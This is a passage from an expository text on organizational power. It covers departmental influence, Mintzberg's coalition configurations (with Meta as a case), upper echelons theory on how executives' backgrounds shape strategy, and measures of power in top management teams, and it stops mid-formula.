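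Both processes can occur in the same firm. The people who solve this year's problem may use their new influence to gain permanent posts, committee seats and a say in choosing their successors. They can also decide what information the firm collects. A finance chief who gained power in a cash crisis might have every division report its cash position weekly but its customer complaints only once a year, so managers would be slower to notice later problems with customers. Pfeffer added in 1981 that people come to expect and value a familiar pattern of influence. Power then becomes authority, and colleagues may defer to a department without asking whether they still depend on it.

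A powerful department may also be able to change the rules. Pondy described such a case at the university that Pfeffer and Salancik had studied. The budget had followed student numbers, which favoured its powerful departments. When students moved to less powerful departments, a directive cut the link between enrolment and budgets. Illinois department heads with many students had already wanted student numbers to count, while those with large grants wanted grants to count.

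In 1989 Ran Lachman published one of the few studies that followed departments over time. He measured their power and its supposed causes twice, about two years apart. The supposed causes were related to power both times, as in the breweries. But the best predictor of a department's later power was its earlier power, and once Lachman allowed for that, changes in the supposed causes did not predict later power. He suggested that coping, centrality and non-substitutability might be signs of power rather than its source.

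His result is a serious problem for the idea that power adjusts quickly, but two years may be too short to detect a slow adjustment. For example, suppose a department's power P changes each year according to

P(next year) = kP(this year) + (1 − k)C,

where C is the power that its current contribution would justify and k measures how much carries over. If k is 0.5, three-quarters of the adjustment to a new situation takes place within two years. If k is 0.95, only about a tenth does, and half the adjustment takes more than 13 years. Lachman's finding counts strongly against the first case and much less against the second. In the second case, though, Salancik and Pfeffer's realignment would come too late for many firms, which would spend a decade under people who had solved a problem that no longer existed.

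### Marketing departments in recent studies

Recent research on departmental power has mostly concerned marketing. *Machtverlust der Marketingabteilung* (Homburg and Vomberg, 2015), a German report on marketing's loss of power, compared 234 business units in 1996 with 178 in 2013, all of which made consumer goods, electronics or machinery. For each of eleven decisions, managers divided 100 points among five departments according to how much influence each department had. The table gives the average points for six of the decisions in each year.

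| Decision | Marketing | Sales | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 24 → 19 | 47 → 50 | 18 → 17 |
| New products | 31 → 24 | 26 → 30 | 8 → 6 |
| Strategic direction of the unit | 39 → 30 | 34 → 41 | 13 → 12 |
| Major capital spending | 14 → 11 | 14 → 16 | 37 → 38 |
| Expansion into new regions | 36 → 21 | 49 → 61 | 11 → 11 |
| Advertising | 62 → 70 | 33 → 25 | 2 → 1 |

Marketing lost influence over pricing, which the managers considered the most important decision for success, and gained it in advertising, which they ranked near the bottom. Sales gained most of what marketing lost. Finance's influence hardly changed, despite much talk in the business literature about the rise of finance executives.

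Homburg and Vomberg also found that business units performed better when marketing was influential. Sales influence had a smaller benefit, and the influence of the other three departments had no significant effect. If departments gained power by contributing to success, marketing should have been gaining it. However, the respondents were marketing, sales and general managers, who may have overstated their own departments' importance. Any such bias would affect the levels of influence in the table more than the changes between the two years, since the same kinds of managers answered both times. The link with performance is only a correlation, and successful firms may be more willing to listen to their marketers.

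A department may have to show others that it copes with uncertainty before it gains power from doing so. *Getting Marketing Back in the Boardroom* draws on interviews with 25 executives at leading Dutch firms and a survey of several hundred managers. The main drivers of marketing's influence were its innovativeness and its accountability, roughly its ability to show what its spending achieves. Marketing had less influence in firms with a short-term outlook. A brand campaign that pays off over ten years may reduce uncertainty about future sales, but managers who look only at this quarter's figures have little reason to reward the department for it.

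Some influences on a department's power come from outside the firm. In *Linked for Success*, Sanwal and Soykoth (2026) interviewed Peter Ebbes, Frank Germann and Rajdeep Grewal about their study of more than 6,000 listed companies between 2007 and 2021. Marketing's power fell over the period, but it tended to be greater in companies whose directors also sat on the boards of firms with powerful marketing departments. The three researchers used instrumental variables to reduce the risk that a hidden factor explained this link. The method isolates the part of the variation in a cause that should be unrelated to such factors. They suspect that directors who have seen marketing produce growth in one company bring the idea to another, but they could not confirm this because they had no record of what the directors discussed.

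If they are right, two marketing departments that do equally useful work could differ in power because their directors have had different experiences elsewhere. In a related argument, Cathy Enz proposed in 1986 that departments whose values resemble those of senior managers have more power, partly because these managers' values affect which uncertainties the firm treats as critical.

### Who sets the rules

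The sociologist Stewart Clegg went further in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, written soon after Hickson and colleagues published their theory. He called it a theory of managerial influence within a context of power that they took for granted. They assumed that the firm already has departments, a division of labour and accepted purposes, and then asked which department does best under these arrangements. They did not explain who made the arrangements or why others accept them.

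The tobacco engineers, for example, had a great deal of influence over daily life in the factory because they could hold up production. That influence mattered only because somebody else had decided that the factory should make cigarettes on those machines and had left repairs to a separate group. Similarly, physicists at Illinois could gain power from grants partly because governments paid for physics and universities valued funded research. A study that compares the physics and French departments takes both facts as given.

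Clegg's objection does not refute the theory's predictions about departments under a fixed set of rules. Physics may well have more power than French for the reasons Pfeffer and Salancik gave. The objection is stronger when the rules themselves are in dispute, as they were when Illinois stopped linking budgets to student numbers. Defenders could apply the theory again by asking who depends on whom in writing the budget rules, which would help if department heads wrote them. But in a company, the board or the chief executive can outsource maintenance or merge marketing into sales. Surveys that only compare departments with one another don't measure this kind of power.

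## How outside owners and insiders divide power in Mintzberg's account

A company's owners can replace its chief executive, close a department or sell the whole business. Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, covered owners and other outsiders in the same theory as managers and staff. He drew together research on power in and around organizations (Mintzberg, 1983) and used it in *Power and Organization Life Cycles* (Mintzberg, 1984) to explain how power shifts as an organization ages.

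Mintzberg sorts people who influence an organization by how much time they give it. Full-time staff, including the chief executive, form the internal coalition. Everyone else with influence belongs to the external coalition, which in Gosendo's (2009) summary includes owners, suppliers, customers, unions, governments and the board of directors. Each coalition has both weak and strong members, so neither is the same as the dominant coalition. The people who set the organization's direction may come from either one.

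### The forms each coalition can take

An external coalition is dominated if one outsider, or a group acting together, holds the balance of power, as a parent company does over a subsidiary. It is divided if a few rivals share power, such as a founding family and a pension fund that want different things. It is passive if no outsider tries to use much power.

Outsiders are likely to be passive when they are numerous and scattered. Mintzberg relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that members of large groups have little reason to act for the common good. For example, a shareholder with 0.01 percent of a company might be able to raise its value by $10 million by spending $20,000 on an investigation. The shareholder would gain only $1,000 from the increase, so they wouldn't investigate.

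The form of the internal coalition depends on which kind of influence prevails. In a personalized coalition, a leader gives orders case by case and may review subordinates' decisions before they take effect. A bureaucratic coalition relies on formal standards for how people work and what they must achieve. In an ideologic coalition, people are united by a shared belief in a mission. In a professional coalition, experts prevail because the work depends on their skills. In a politicized coalition, conflict has displaced these other kinds of influence, and people pursue their own goals through alliances, privileged information and whatever other means they have.

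### Why an outside owner breeds bureaucracy

Mintzberg connects the two coalitions with four propositions, one of which is that a dominated external coalition encourages a bureaucratic internal one. An outside owner wants to control the company without managing it, because an owner who managed it full time would no longer be an outsider. The most effective way to keep that control is to appoint the chief executive, set clear goals that a reporting system can track, and hold him or her responsible for the results.

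Suppose a conglomerate buys the appliance maker and demands a return of 12 percent a year. The new chief executive, whose job depends on that figure, gives production a target for unit costs and sales a target for margins. Each department then needs budgets, procedures and monthly reports to show whether it is meeting its target. Decisions move up to headquarters because a plant manager who improvises could make the firm miss the 12 percent. Aims that are hard to measure, such as a reputation for durable products, are likely to get less attention even if the owner values them.

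Mintzberg cites six studies from 1969 to 1975 that link outside control of an organization with centralization or formal rules inside it. The link fits his explanation, though organizations that already rely on formal rules may be easier for outsiders to control.

Mintzberg also proposes that a divided external coalition encourages a politicized internal one, and vice versa. Managers who are losing an argument look for outside allies, and outsiders who disagree pull departments in different directions. If the appliance maker's sales chief enlists a large retailer and its production chief enlists the union, the retailer and the union soon come into conflict too.

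Mintzberg also proposes that any internal coalition with a single, settled form of influence tends to make outsiders passive. A strong leader resists interference, believers unite against outsiders, and experts tell outsiders that they don't understand the work. In bureaucracies, administrators try to control outsiders as well as workers. Combined with his claim about owners, this means that an outside owner builds up the administrators who may later escape the owner's control.

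Mintzberg argues that all other combinations produce moderate or intense conflict, though some still work. A symphony orchestra, for example, needs both a conductor's personal leadership and the musicians' expertise, and it tolerates the tension between them.

### Six configurations and their goals

The three external and five internal forms can pair in fifteen ways. Mintzberg expects six of these pairs to be the most common and calls them "configurations". The goals in the table come from both his account and Gosendo's summary.

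| Configuration | External coalition | Internal coalition | Who holds power | Goals pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Dominated | Bureaucratic | An outside owner, or outsiders acting together | The outsiders' measurable targets |
| Closed system | Passive | Bureaucratic | Senior managers and the analysts who design the controls | The organization's own interests, especially growth |
| Autocracy | Passive | Personalized | The chief executive | Whatever the chief executive wants |
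| Missionary | Passive | Ideologic | Members, more or less equally | The mission |
| Meritocracy | Passive | Professional | Experts | Largely the experts' own aims |
| Political arena | Divided | Politicized | Several rivals, or nobody in particular | Shifting and inconsistent |

In Mintzberg's account, an instrument and a closed system can look identical from the inside, with the same budgets, job descriptions and monthly reports. The difference is that outside owners set the goals of an instrument, while insiders set those of a closed system.

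In Mintzberg's scheme, the bargaining that Cyert and March saw in every firm prevails only in the configuration he calls the political arena. In the others, one kind of influence is strong enough to limit it. Cyert and March would still expect a firm with a dominant owner to pursue several inconsistent targets, while Mintzberg would expect the owner's targets to take priority most of the time.

### One firm from founding to decline

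Mintzberg counted 36 conceivable transitions between configurations, including those from a configuration to a new version of itself, and thought examples of all 36 were easy to find. He built his life-cycle model from eleven that seemed to result from forces inside the organization. Outside shocks can cause any of the others. For example, the battery maker's switch to solid-state cells might shift power from administrators to chemists at any point in the company's life.

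New organizations tend to begin as autocracies because they have no procedures or traditions to rely on, and because outsiders who demanded too much could destroy them. Suppose an engineer founded the appliance maker, hired its first workers and settled every dispute in person. If this founder had $50 million to invest, the company might build the new plant simply because the founder loved factories.

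The autocracy breaks down because it depends on one person. When the founder dies or loses touch, nobody else has the knowledge or the will to take over, and many firms fail. In others, followers turn a charismatic founder's ideas into a creed, and the firm becomes a missionary organization. Experts take over if the work depends on them, and managers may do so if the company already has a large administration. Outsiders take over many firms, and in this example the founder's heirs sell to the conglomerate that wants 12 percent. Of the three investment plans, only the refit meets that target.

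Staff may resist such a change. Jean-Paul Larcon and Roland Reitter described a French maker of fine furniture whose employees fought its American parent's attempts to impose bureaucratic controls and conventional mass production. Mintzberg expects most transitions to involve a brief period of open confrontation or uneasy alliance.

This means of control fails because the owner's attention is limited. A company becomes harder to watch from outside as it grows, and its managers can make it harder still by diversifying, which may also spread its shares among more holders. Suppose the conglomerate sells its stake to thousands of small investors. The managers keep the reporting system but change its top-level target. They now choose the wider product range, which promises more sales but a lower return than the refit.

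This transition to a closed system has the most evidence. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had documented the spread of share ownership in large American corporations, and Mintzberg cites work from the 1960s on how widely held companies came to favour growth over profit. But ownership can become concentrated again. Since the 1960s, pension funds and index funds have gathered large blocks of shares in most big American companies, so a passive external coalition is less certain than when he wrote.

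A closed system can last for decades, partly because junior managers sometimes oust seniors who have lost touch. It eventually breaks down because, without outside control, the managers grow arrogant and quarrel over the surplus, while outsiders begin to question why they should be in charge. At the appliance maker, the finance chief finds an ally in an investment fund, and the sales and production chiefs turn to the retailer and the union. The company announces the wider range, cancels half of it, and starts a plant that it can't run at full capacity.

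Mintzberg doubts that an established organization can often escape this state. It may survive for a long time if it has a protected market or government support. Once it loses that advantage, the conflict intensifies and destroys it, unless a very strong leader takes control and the organization becomes an autocracy again.

### Meta as a founder's autocracy

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, seems to have remained an autocracy. Its class B shares carry ten votes each and its class A shares carry one. In its annual report for 2022, Meta told investors that Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, could decide the outcome of any shareholder vote.

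In 2022, Meta's virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, lost $13.7 billion. In October the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter urging Meta to cap spending on such products at $5 billion a year and cut its payroll costs by at least a fifth. Zuckerberg announced more than 11,000 job cuts in November, about 13 percent of the staff, but Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion the following year. He may have cut jobs because of investors or because revenue was falling, but outsiders had little visible effect on the project that mattered most to him.

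The autocracy label fits Meta less well in other respects. Autocracies are typically small, since one person can't control a large organization by giving orders, and Meta had about 86,000 employees at the end of 2022. A company that size needs formal procedures, and Meta also depends on engineers whose work its founder can't check in detail. Its internal coalition therefore mixes personalized, bureaucratic and professional influence. Mintzberg accepts that some founders keep control for decades, citing Henry Ford, but he would expect more conflict from such a mixture than from a pure autocracy.

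Zuckerberg also fits partly in both coalitions. He is an insider by the time he spends working at the firm, but he can't be removed because he holds an owner's power, his shareholder votes. The typology has no separate category for share classes, although they explain why selling stock to the public did not weaken his control.

Meta's external coalition is also active outside shareholder meetings. Apple changed its privacy rules for iPhone apps in 2021, and Meta's finance chief estimated that this would reduce the company's 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty and an order about users' privacy. The order required Meta to review new products for privacy risks and set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and it required Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter. The commission chose written procedures and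 regular reports to control one part of the business without managing it. Mintzberg expects a powerful outsider to behave this way, even though Meta as a whole is not an instrument.

### Tests of the scheme

Mintzberg reached his six configurations and their sequence by argument, with support from other people's case studies. He presented the model as one of many possible ones and admitted that the evidence was thinnest on how organizations die. The model is hard to refute with individual cases because, if a company skips a stage or goes backwards, a defender can say that an outside force intervened. A fair test would have to follow many organizations for decades and count the transitions.

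Most of the direct studies come from Brazil, where the psychologist Maria das Graças Torres da Paz built a questionnaire on the configurations in 1996. In her first results, autocracy, missionary, meritocracy and closed system appeared as separate patterns, but answers about the instrument and the political arena grouped together. This fits poorly with the theory, which treats the instrument as one of the calmest configurations and the political arena as the one with the most conflict.

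Vargas (1998), in *Configuração de poder nas organizações*, gave the questionnaire to 1,013 employees of Embrapa, Brazil's state agricultural research company. On a five-point scale, staff gave missionary the highest average, 3.91, and meritocracy the second highest, 3.19, although a company with so many scientists ought to be a meritocracy. In theory the two are unlikely to occur together, because experts' higher status conflicts with the equality of believers. Vargas suggests that Embrapa's researchers were loyal as well as expert because it had hired many of them straight from university and paid for their postgraduate training. The scientific staff rated Embrapa as less of a meritocracy than the support staff did. Since people's view of who has power depends on their position in the organization, average ratings are a doubtful guide to who actually decides.

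Later results gave the typology more support. Paz and Neiva (2014), in *O Poder discriminante da escala de configuração do poder organizacional*, surveyed 3,589 people in about twenty organizations and found that all six configurations helped distinguish the organizations from one another. This shows that the categories reflect real differences between workplaces. The study does not test whether a dominant outsider causes bureaucracy, because its questionnaire scores whole configurations.

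Dessen and Paz surveyed 319 workers in *Bem-Estar Pessoal nas Organizações* and found that well-being was higher among those who saw their organization as a missionary or a closed system, and lower among those who saw it as an instrument. The closed system and the instrument both have a bureaucratic internal coalition, so the difference suggests that employees notice whether outsiders are in control, though unhappy employees may also be quicker to blame outsiders.

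Research on performance gives the scheme less support. Mintzberg matched the power configurations to his earlier typology of organizational structures. An autocracy, for example, has a simple structure. Drago (1998), in *Mintzberg's "pentagon" and organization positioning*, surveyed 91 American chief executives and found no link between having one of the ideal structures and performing well. Firms with simple structures seemed to do best, but hybrids also did well. The result counts against the idea that pure types work better, but provides little evidence about whose goals a firm pursues.

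In *Understanding Organizations Finally*, Mintzberg reduces the basic forms of organization to four and calls them simplifications of reality. He treats the instrument and the closed system as variants of one form, the "Programmed Machine". That is reasonable for a book about how organizations arrange their work, but it groups a subsidiary that obeys its owner with a company run for its managers' benefit.

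Embrapa provides slight evidence about the life cycle. Staff with more than fifteen years' service were the most likely to see it as a missionary, and those with five years or less the least likely. Vargas thought this meant the founding ideology was fading, and predicted that meritocracy would replace it as the older staff retired. But employees who never shared the ideology may have left sooner, in which case the gap between old and new staff could persist for as long as Embrapa exists.

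## How executives' experience and values shape strategy

In Mintzberg's autocracy, the firm pursues whatever its chief executive wants, but Mintzberg's theory does not predict what that will be. Hambrick and Mason tried to fill this gap in 1984 with upper echelons theory, which explains strategy by executives' experience and values. At the time, many researchers explained strategy by industry conditions or thought organizations had too much inertia for managers to matter. Hambrick and Mason started from Cyert and March's dominant coalition and Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people know too little and think too slowly to work out the best choice.

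### From information to choice

A chief executive could attend to thousands of things, including prices, rivals, staff disputes, new laws and machine faults, but nobody can take in all of them. According to a guide from Newcastle University, Hambrick and Mason described a sequence of filters between the situation and the executive's picture of it. Executives first direct their attention to only some parts of the firm and its surroundings, which limits their field of vision. They then notice only some of what lies within that field, which is called selective perception. Finally, they interpret what they have noticed and choose a strategy based on that interpretation. If an executive never hears from customers, for example, their complaints never reach the later steps.

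Experience shapes strategy through what Hambrick and Mason called the cognitive base, which is what executives know or assume about future events, their options and the likely consequences. Values are principles for ranking those options and consequences. Both filter what executives notice and how they interpret it, but values also affect the choice directly. For example, an executive may conclude that closing a plant would be profitable and still refuse to close it.

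### Two readings of one fall in sales

Suppose the appliance maker's sales fall by 8 percent in a year. One possible chief executive trained in finance and the other in engineering, and both receive the same reports. (The details are invented.)

| Step | Finance-trained executive | Engineering-trained executive |
|---|---|---|
| Field of vision | Studies the accounts and talks to lenders | Studies test results and visits the factory |
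| Selective perception | Notices heavy discounts and unsold stock | Notices that motor failures have doubled |
| Interpretation | The firm makes too many models that earn too little | Customers are leaving for more reliable machines |
| Choice | Drop the weakest models | Redesign the motor |

Both executives may want to restore profits, but they favor different plans because they disagree about what went wrong. If they discussed their views, they might agree on a plan.

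Suppose they compare notes and agree that dropping models would return 11 percent a year and cost 300 jobs, while the redesign would return 6 percent and cost none. The engineer still prefers the redesign, out of concern for the workers or pride in a well-made machine. More information won't settle this disagreement, because the two executives want different things. The three chiefs who accepted the same forecasts for the $50 million investment disagreed for the same reason.

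The best-known evidence that careers affect perception comes from a 1958 study in which DeWitt Dearborn and Simon asked 23 managers to read a long case about a steel company and name the problem its new president should deal with first. According to *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a textbook chapter on selective perception, 83 percent of the sales managers put sales first, against 29 percent of the others. Those percentages represent five of only six sales managers and five of the seventeen others.

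Later results were more mixed. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional Background as A Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception*, found that top executives' functional experience affected which changes they saw in the firm's effectiveness, but not which changes they saw in its environment. So our two executives might both notice a new rival but disagree about what had gone wrong inside the company. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated the 1958 study and a later one, and found that managers saw more broadly when researchers encouraged them to name more problems. Some of the difference in what executives notice may therefore depend on how a chairman or consultant asks the question. Experience in an area was also more often associated with overlooking certain problems than with noticing them.

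### Predictions from age, career and schooling

Hambrick and Mason turned their theory into propositions about traits that researchers could look up. The table summarizes several of these propositions and the reasoning behind them.

| Trait | Prediction | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Firms with younger managers take more risks, grow faster and have more variable profits | Older managers may have less stamina, more attachment to existing arrangements and more concern for financial security |
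| Functional track | Managers from sales, marketing or product research favour new products, advertising and control of distribution | They learned to look for growth, while managers from production or accounting learned to look for efficiency |
| Education | More formal education goes with more innovation | Schooling may indicate an ability to handle complex information and tolerate ambiguity |
| Tenure | Long service in the firm goes with fewer moves into new territory | Long-serving managers have seen fewer alternatives and have more invested in the present strategy |
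| Team heterogeneity | Similar teams are more profitable in stable conditions, and mixed teams in turbulent ones | Similar people agree quickly, while mixed groups bring more perspectives to unfamiliar problems |

The categories are coarse. An engineer who designed products would count as coming from an output function, but one who ran a factory would not, though both might have the same degree. Executives' beliefs or their values could explain most of the propositions equally well. An older executive may avoid a risky product because most such products have failed, or because a failure would endanger a comfortable retirement.

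### Demographic traits and the black box

Hambrick and Mason used traits such as age, degrees and past jobs as stand-ins for executives' psychology, which is hard to measure. Few chief executives will take a personality test for a researcher, but these traits are often public. They also make results easier to check, because two researchers who look up the same person's age will get the same number.

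Critics replied that a trait can predict a strategy without explaining it. *The Black Box of Organizational Demography* (Lawrence, 1997) examines the claim that people are more likely to leave diverse groups. Members of such groups may communicate badly, come into conflict and then quit, but a researcher who measures only diversity and departures has tested none of these steps. Lawrence showed that a single demographic finding could support several mutually exclusive theories, and that earlier research gave these theories only weak support.

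Richard Priem and colleagues argued in 1999 that researchers could not tell which underlying quality a trait such as age captured. Oppong (2014), in *Upper echelons theory revisited*, explains why this limits the findings' practical use. A firm that replaces a long-serving manager with a young one also changes the team's skills, friendships and balance of power, so it cannot count on the effect the studies associate with youth.

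Age can be a misleading stand-in for a manager's appetite for risk. *Testing the Upper Echelons Theory in the European context* (Ramos, 2015) used records of European companies from 2004 to 2013, with a largest sample of 634 firms and 2,417 managers. Firms with older managers grew more slowly in the long run, as the theory predicts. But they also had more debt and more volatile profit margins, whereas the theory predicts that older managers take less risk. Ramos suggests that European firms depend heavily on loans and that lenders favour experienced managers. If so, age partly measures how much banks trust a manager, and a firm's debt is weak evidence of its manager's appetite for risk. *Toward a Stakeholder View of Upper Echelons* (2024), a review of research on how outsiders judge executives, classes such reactions as "second-order effects" of executives' traits, separate from the effects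 of executives' own decisions.

Hambrick largely accepted the criticism. In a passage quoted in *Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons*, he wrote that the processes converting executives' profiles into strategic choices "still remain largely a mystery". He kept the central premise in *Upper echelons theory* (Hambrick, 2007), but narrowed the conditions under which it should hold. Executives' traits should predict strategy better when executives have room to act, and when researchers study the people who actually make a given decision, who may be only part of the top team.

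Another refinement is job demands, meaning how difficult an executive finds the job. Executives under heavy pressure fall back on shortcuts and whatever worked before, so their backgrounds should show clearly in their choices. Those with time and good staff can study the problem, so their choices should fit the circumstances more closely. If the appliance maker had a loan due next month, the finance-trained executive would be more likely to choose a familiar remedy. These refinements help predict when a trait will matter, but they don't settle what the trait stands for.

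### Measuring personality

A more direct response was to measure executives' psychology from a distance. In *It's All about Me* (2007), Chatterjee and Hambrick studied narcissism among 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They defined narcissism as a very inflated view of oneself and a preoccupation with having others confirm it. Their measure combined the prominence of the executive's photograph in the annual report, the executive's prominence in press releases, the use of "I" and "me" in interviews, and pay relative to the firm's second-highest-paid executive.

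Companies with more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme and fluctuated more, but on average they performed no better or worse than other firms. Measuring narcissism gets closer to an executive's psychology than recording age or schooling, and it suggests a motive for bold moves, which attract attention. Yet the four signs of narcissism are also indirect measures. A chief executive may earn far more than the next executive because the board depends on that person, and a publicity department may choose the photograph.

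Pavlína Honsová, Aleš Kubíček and Daniela Pauknerová combined 124 studies of narcissistic chief executives, covering research up to 2025. They could not determine whether such executives help or harm performance, according to *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from Prague University of Economics and Business. Honsová partly blames unreliable measures, including the size of an executive's signature. Executives' self-ratings often show weak or negative links with performance, while ratings by other people suggest small positive ones.

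In *Social, Behavioral, and Cognitive Influences on Upper Echelons During Strategy Process*, Bromiley and Rau (2016) reviewed 149 articles from about a decade. They found that research on executives' personalities and team processes had grown rapidly, but that much remained to be done on how executives process information, the step on which the rest of Hambrick and Mason's sequence depends.

### Beliefs about means and values about ends

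Writers on upper echelons often conflate the claim that executives' beliefs shape how a firm pursues its goals with the claim that their values shape the goals themselves. The finance-trained and engineering-trained executives illustrated the first claim when they disagreed about why sales fell, and the second when they agreed on the facts but preferred different plans. *How and Why Top Executives Influence Innovation* (2025), a review of more than 100 articles, similarly distinguishes cognitions from motivations.

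The first claim has more evidence, including the mixed results of the perception studies and a large literature linking executives' careers to their strategies, though a career can change someone's values as well as their beliefs. *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* provides cleaner evidence about method. It found that some chief executives followed formal, rigorous procedures, while others relied on instinct and habit. It compared people who had attended Harvard Business School just before and just after a change in the required strategy course, and traced part of the difference in their methods to the course, which need not have changed what they wanted a company to achieve.

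Fewer studies address the effect of executives' values, but some measure values fairly directly. In *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013) classified 249 American chief executives as more liberal or conservative based on their political donations over the ten years before they took the job. Firms under liberal chief executives made greater advances in corporate social responsibility, which includes pollution and the treatment of staff, and the link was stronger where the chief executive had more power. Conservatives cut back on these efforts when profits were poor, while liberals were more likely to persist.

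Liberal chief executives kept up social responsibility in bad years, which suggests that they treated it as an end in itself. But they would also have kept it up if they expected it to be profitable over ten years, and people tend to see practical merit in whatever their ideology favours. The link between liberal chief executives and social responsibility is also not certain. Oleg Petrenko and colleagues did not find it in 2016, although the pooled evidence supports it. Ozgen, Sim and colleagues (2026) combined 420 studies in *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* and found that firms with liberal chief executives did more that counted as responsible and less that counted as irresponsible. Firms with narcissistic chief executives did more of both, which fits a wish for attention better than a concern for others.

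Surveys can show more directly which goals executives would choose. Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011), in *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, surveyed the directors and chief executives of all public companies in Sweden, using short cases based on famous lawsuits in which shareholders' interests conflicted with those of other groups. People who cared more about achievement, power and independence, and less about everyone's welfare, sided more with shareholders. Directors who represented employees were less pro-shareholder but still often sided with them. Licht and Adams, in *Shareholders and stakeholders around the world*, confirmed the link with personal values among more than 900 directors of firms in 23 countries. The answers concern hypothetical decisions, and directors may behave differently when a real owner is watching.

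Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, followed companies in the United States and Denmark after they appointed a chief executive with a business degree. Within five years, wages fell by 6 percent in the United States and 3 percent in Denmark, relative to firms whose chief executives had no such degree. Workers' share of the firm's income fell by 5 and 3 percentage points, respectively. Output, investment and employment grew no faster than at those other firms. In an earlier version of the work, Acemoglu and colleagues found that when export demand rose for reasons outside the firm's control, only managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with workers.

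If business schools had mainly taught better ways to produce and sell, we would expect faster growth. The results look more like a shift of income from workers to owners, which suggests a change in whose interests the firm served. But managers without business degrees may have paid well because they thought it kept workers productive, in which case the two groups differed in their beliefs about how to achieve the firm's goals. The researchers attribute the effect to practices and values acquired in business education, but their data do not separate the effect of practices from that of values.

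Values can also influence beliefs. *Opening the black box* (2025), based on 31 interviews in Pakistan, found that liberal managers of social programmes gathered information from many groups and checked it repeatedly, while conservative managers searched more selectively and preferred evidence that confirmed their views. This complicates the earlier test of letting two executives compare notes, because if values lead the engineer to discount the accounts, a conflict over goals may look like a dispute about the facts.

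Employees' values matter too. *Red, blue, and purple firms* measures the political leanings of employees at Fortune 500 companies by their political donations, and finds that firms with more liberal staff engaged in more social responsibility. The link was stronger in firms that relied heavily on skilled people, who are hard to replace. A chief executive at such a firm may therefore adopt a goal that employees favor so that they stay, whatever the executive's own values.

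## Measuring who holds power in the top team

Researchers who test upper echelons theory often summarize a top team by its members' average age, tenure or schooling, which treats all the members as equally powerful. Suppose a 64-year-old chief executive makes nearly every major decision and has three colleagues aged 44. The team's average age is 49, but if age affects strategy, the firm will probably act like one with a 64-year-old in charge.

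### Power weights

A formula can allow for unequal power. Suppose member i wants the firm to choose x_i, such as an amount to spend, and has a power weight w_i, the share of influence that member has over the decision. The weights sum to 1, and the firm chooses

x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n.

A plain average is the special case in which every weight is 1/n.

Suppose the appliance maker can now split its $50 million, and its three chiefs must decide how much to spend on a wider product range. The production chief wants to spend $5 million, the finance chief $15 million and the sales chief $40 million.

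| How they decide | Spending on the wider range |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | $20 million |
| Sales has a weight of 0.6, the others 0.2 each | $28 million |
| Production has a weight of 0.6, the others 0.2 each | $14 million |
| Majority votes between pairs of amounts | $15 million |
| Each chief can refuse to go above their own figure | $5 million |

Spending doubles from $14 million to $28 million when power moves from production to sales, even though no chief's preference has changed. Under majority voting, the result is the finance chief's figure of $15 million, assuming each chief prefers amounts closer to their own figure. Finance and sales outvote production on any lower amount, and finance and production outvote sales on any higher one. An outsider might wrongly conclude that finance runs the company, but the finance chief gets this result only because their figure is in the middle.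 If each chief has a veto, the one who wants to spend the least decides the amount.

There is some evidence that a weighted average describes how real groups decide, though Csaszar and Eklund doubted it. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, cite experiments from 1966 in which groups settled near the average of their members' earlier judgments, even after discussing them. They also cite experiments in which discussion made groups more extreme, so the formula is a rough approximation at best.

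It also has too many unknowns for researchers to work out the weights from a firm's choices. If the appliance maker spends $28 million, the sales chief may be powerful, or the finance chief may have come to like the wider range, so researchers need separate evidence of power.

The same problem affects studies of how much team members differ. Pitcher and Smith spent eight years studying the top teams of a global financial services company. They report in *Top Management Team Heterogeneity* (2001) that power confounded every measure of diversity they examined. For example, one unusual newcomer may make a team look diverse but will hardly affect its decisions if nobody listens to them.

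### Finkelstein's four dimensions

The best-known attempt to measure executives' power starts from Thompson's idea of an inner circle. Most large firms have many officers, but Finkelstein (1991) pointed out in *Power in Top Management Teams* that a smaller group usually sets policy. In the version he published in 1992, he argued that managers gain power by coping with uncertainty, whether it comes from colleagues and the board or from outside the firm. He divided their power into four dimensions and chose indicators that researchers could mostly find in public records.

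| Dimension | Where the power comes from | Main indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Formal position | Share of the team with higher titles, pay relative to the best-paid manager, number of titles held |
| Ownership | Standing as an owner or an owner's relative | Shareholdings, being a founder or related to one |
| Expert | Ability to deal with customers, suppliers, technology and government | Experience that matches the firm's main problems, number of functions worked in, number of positions held |
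| Prestige | Reputation and contacts outside the firm | Seats on other companies' boards and on non-profit boards, elite education |

Finkelstein tested these dimensions in three studies, using data on 1,763 top managers at 102 American firms between 1978 and 1982, and found strong support for them. He also asked 444 managers to rate their own and their colleagues' influence on strategic decisions. According to Adams and colleagues, managers with a seat on the board received higher ratings than managers without one, even when Finkelstein left out the chief executives. A board seat is therefore a reasonable sign of influence, at least as other managers see it.

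The four dimensions do not by themselves give each executive a single power weight. Suppose the appliance maker's production chief has a board seat and the second-highest salary but no shares, while the founder's son runs a small division and owns 15 percent of the company. The production chief has more structural power and the son has more ownership power. To say who has more power overall, a researcher would need to know how large a shareholding gives as much power as a board seat, and this probably differs between firms.

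### The order of names in Chinese annual reports

Ke, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Top Management Team Power in China*, tried to avoid this problem by using a ranking that companies produce themselves. Most listed Chinese firms do not name their top managers in alphabetical order in their annual reports, and directors and executives told the researchers that the order reflects power. For a manager who comes r-th in a team of n, they defined

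power = 1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1),

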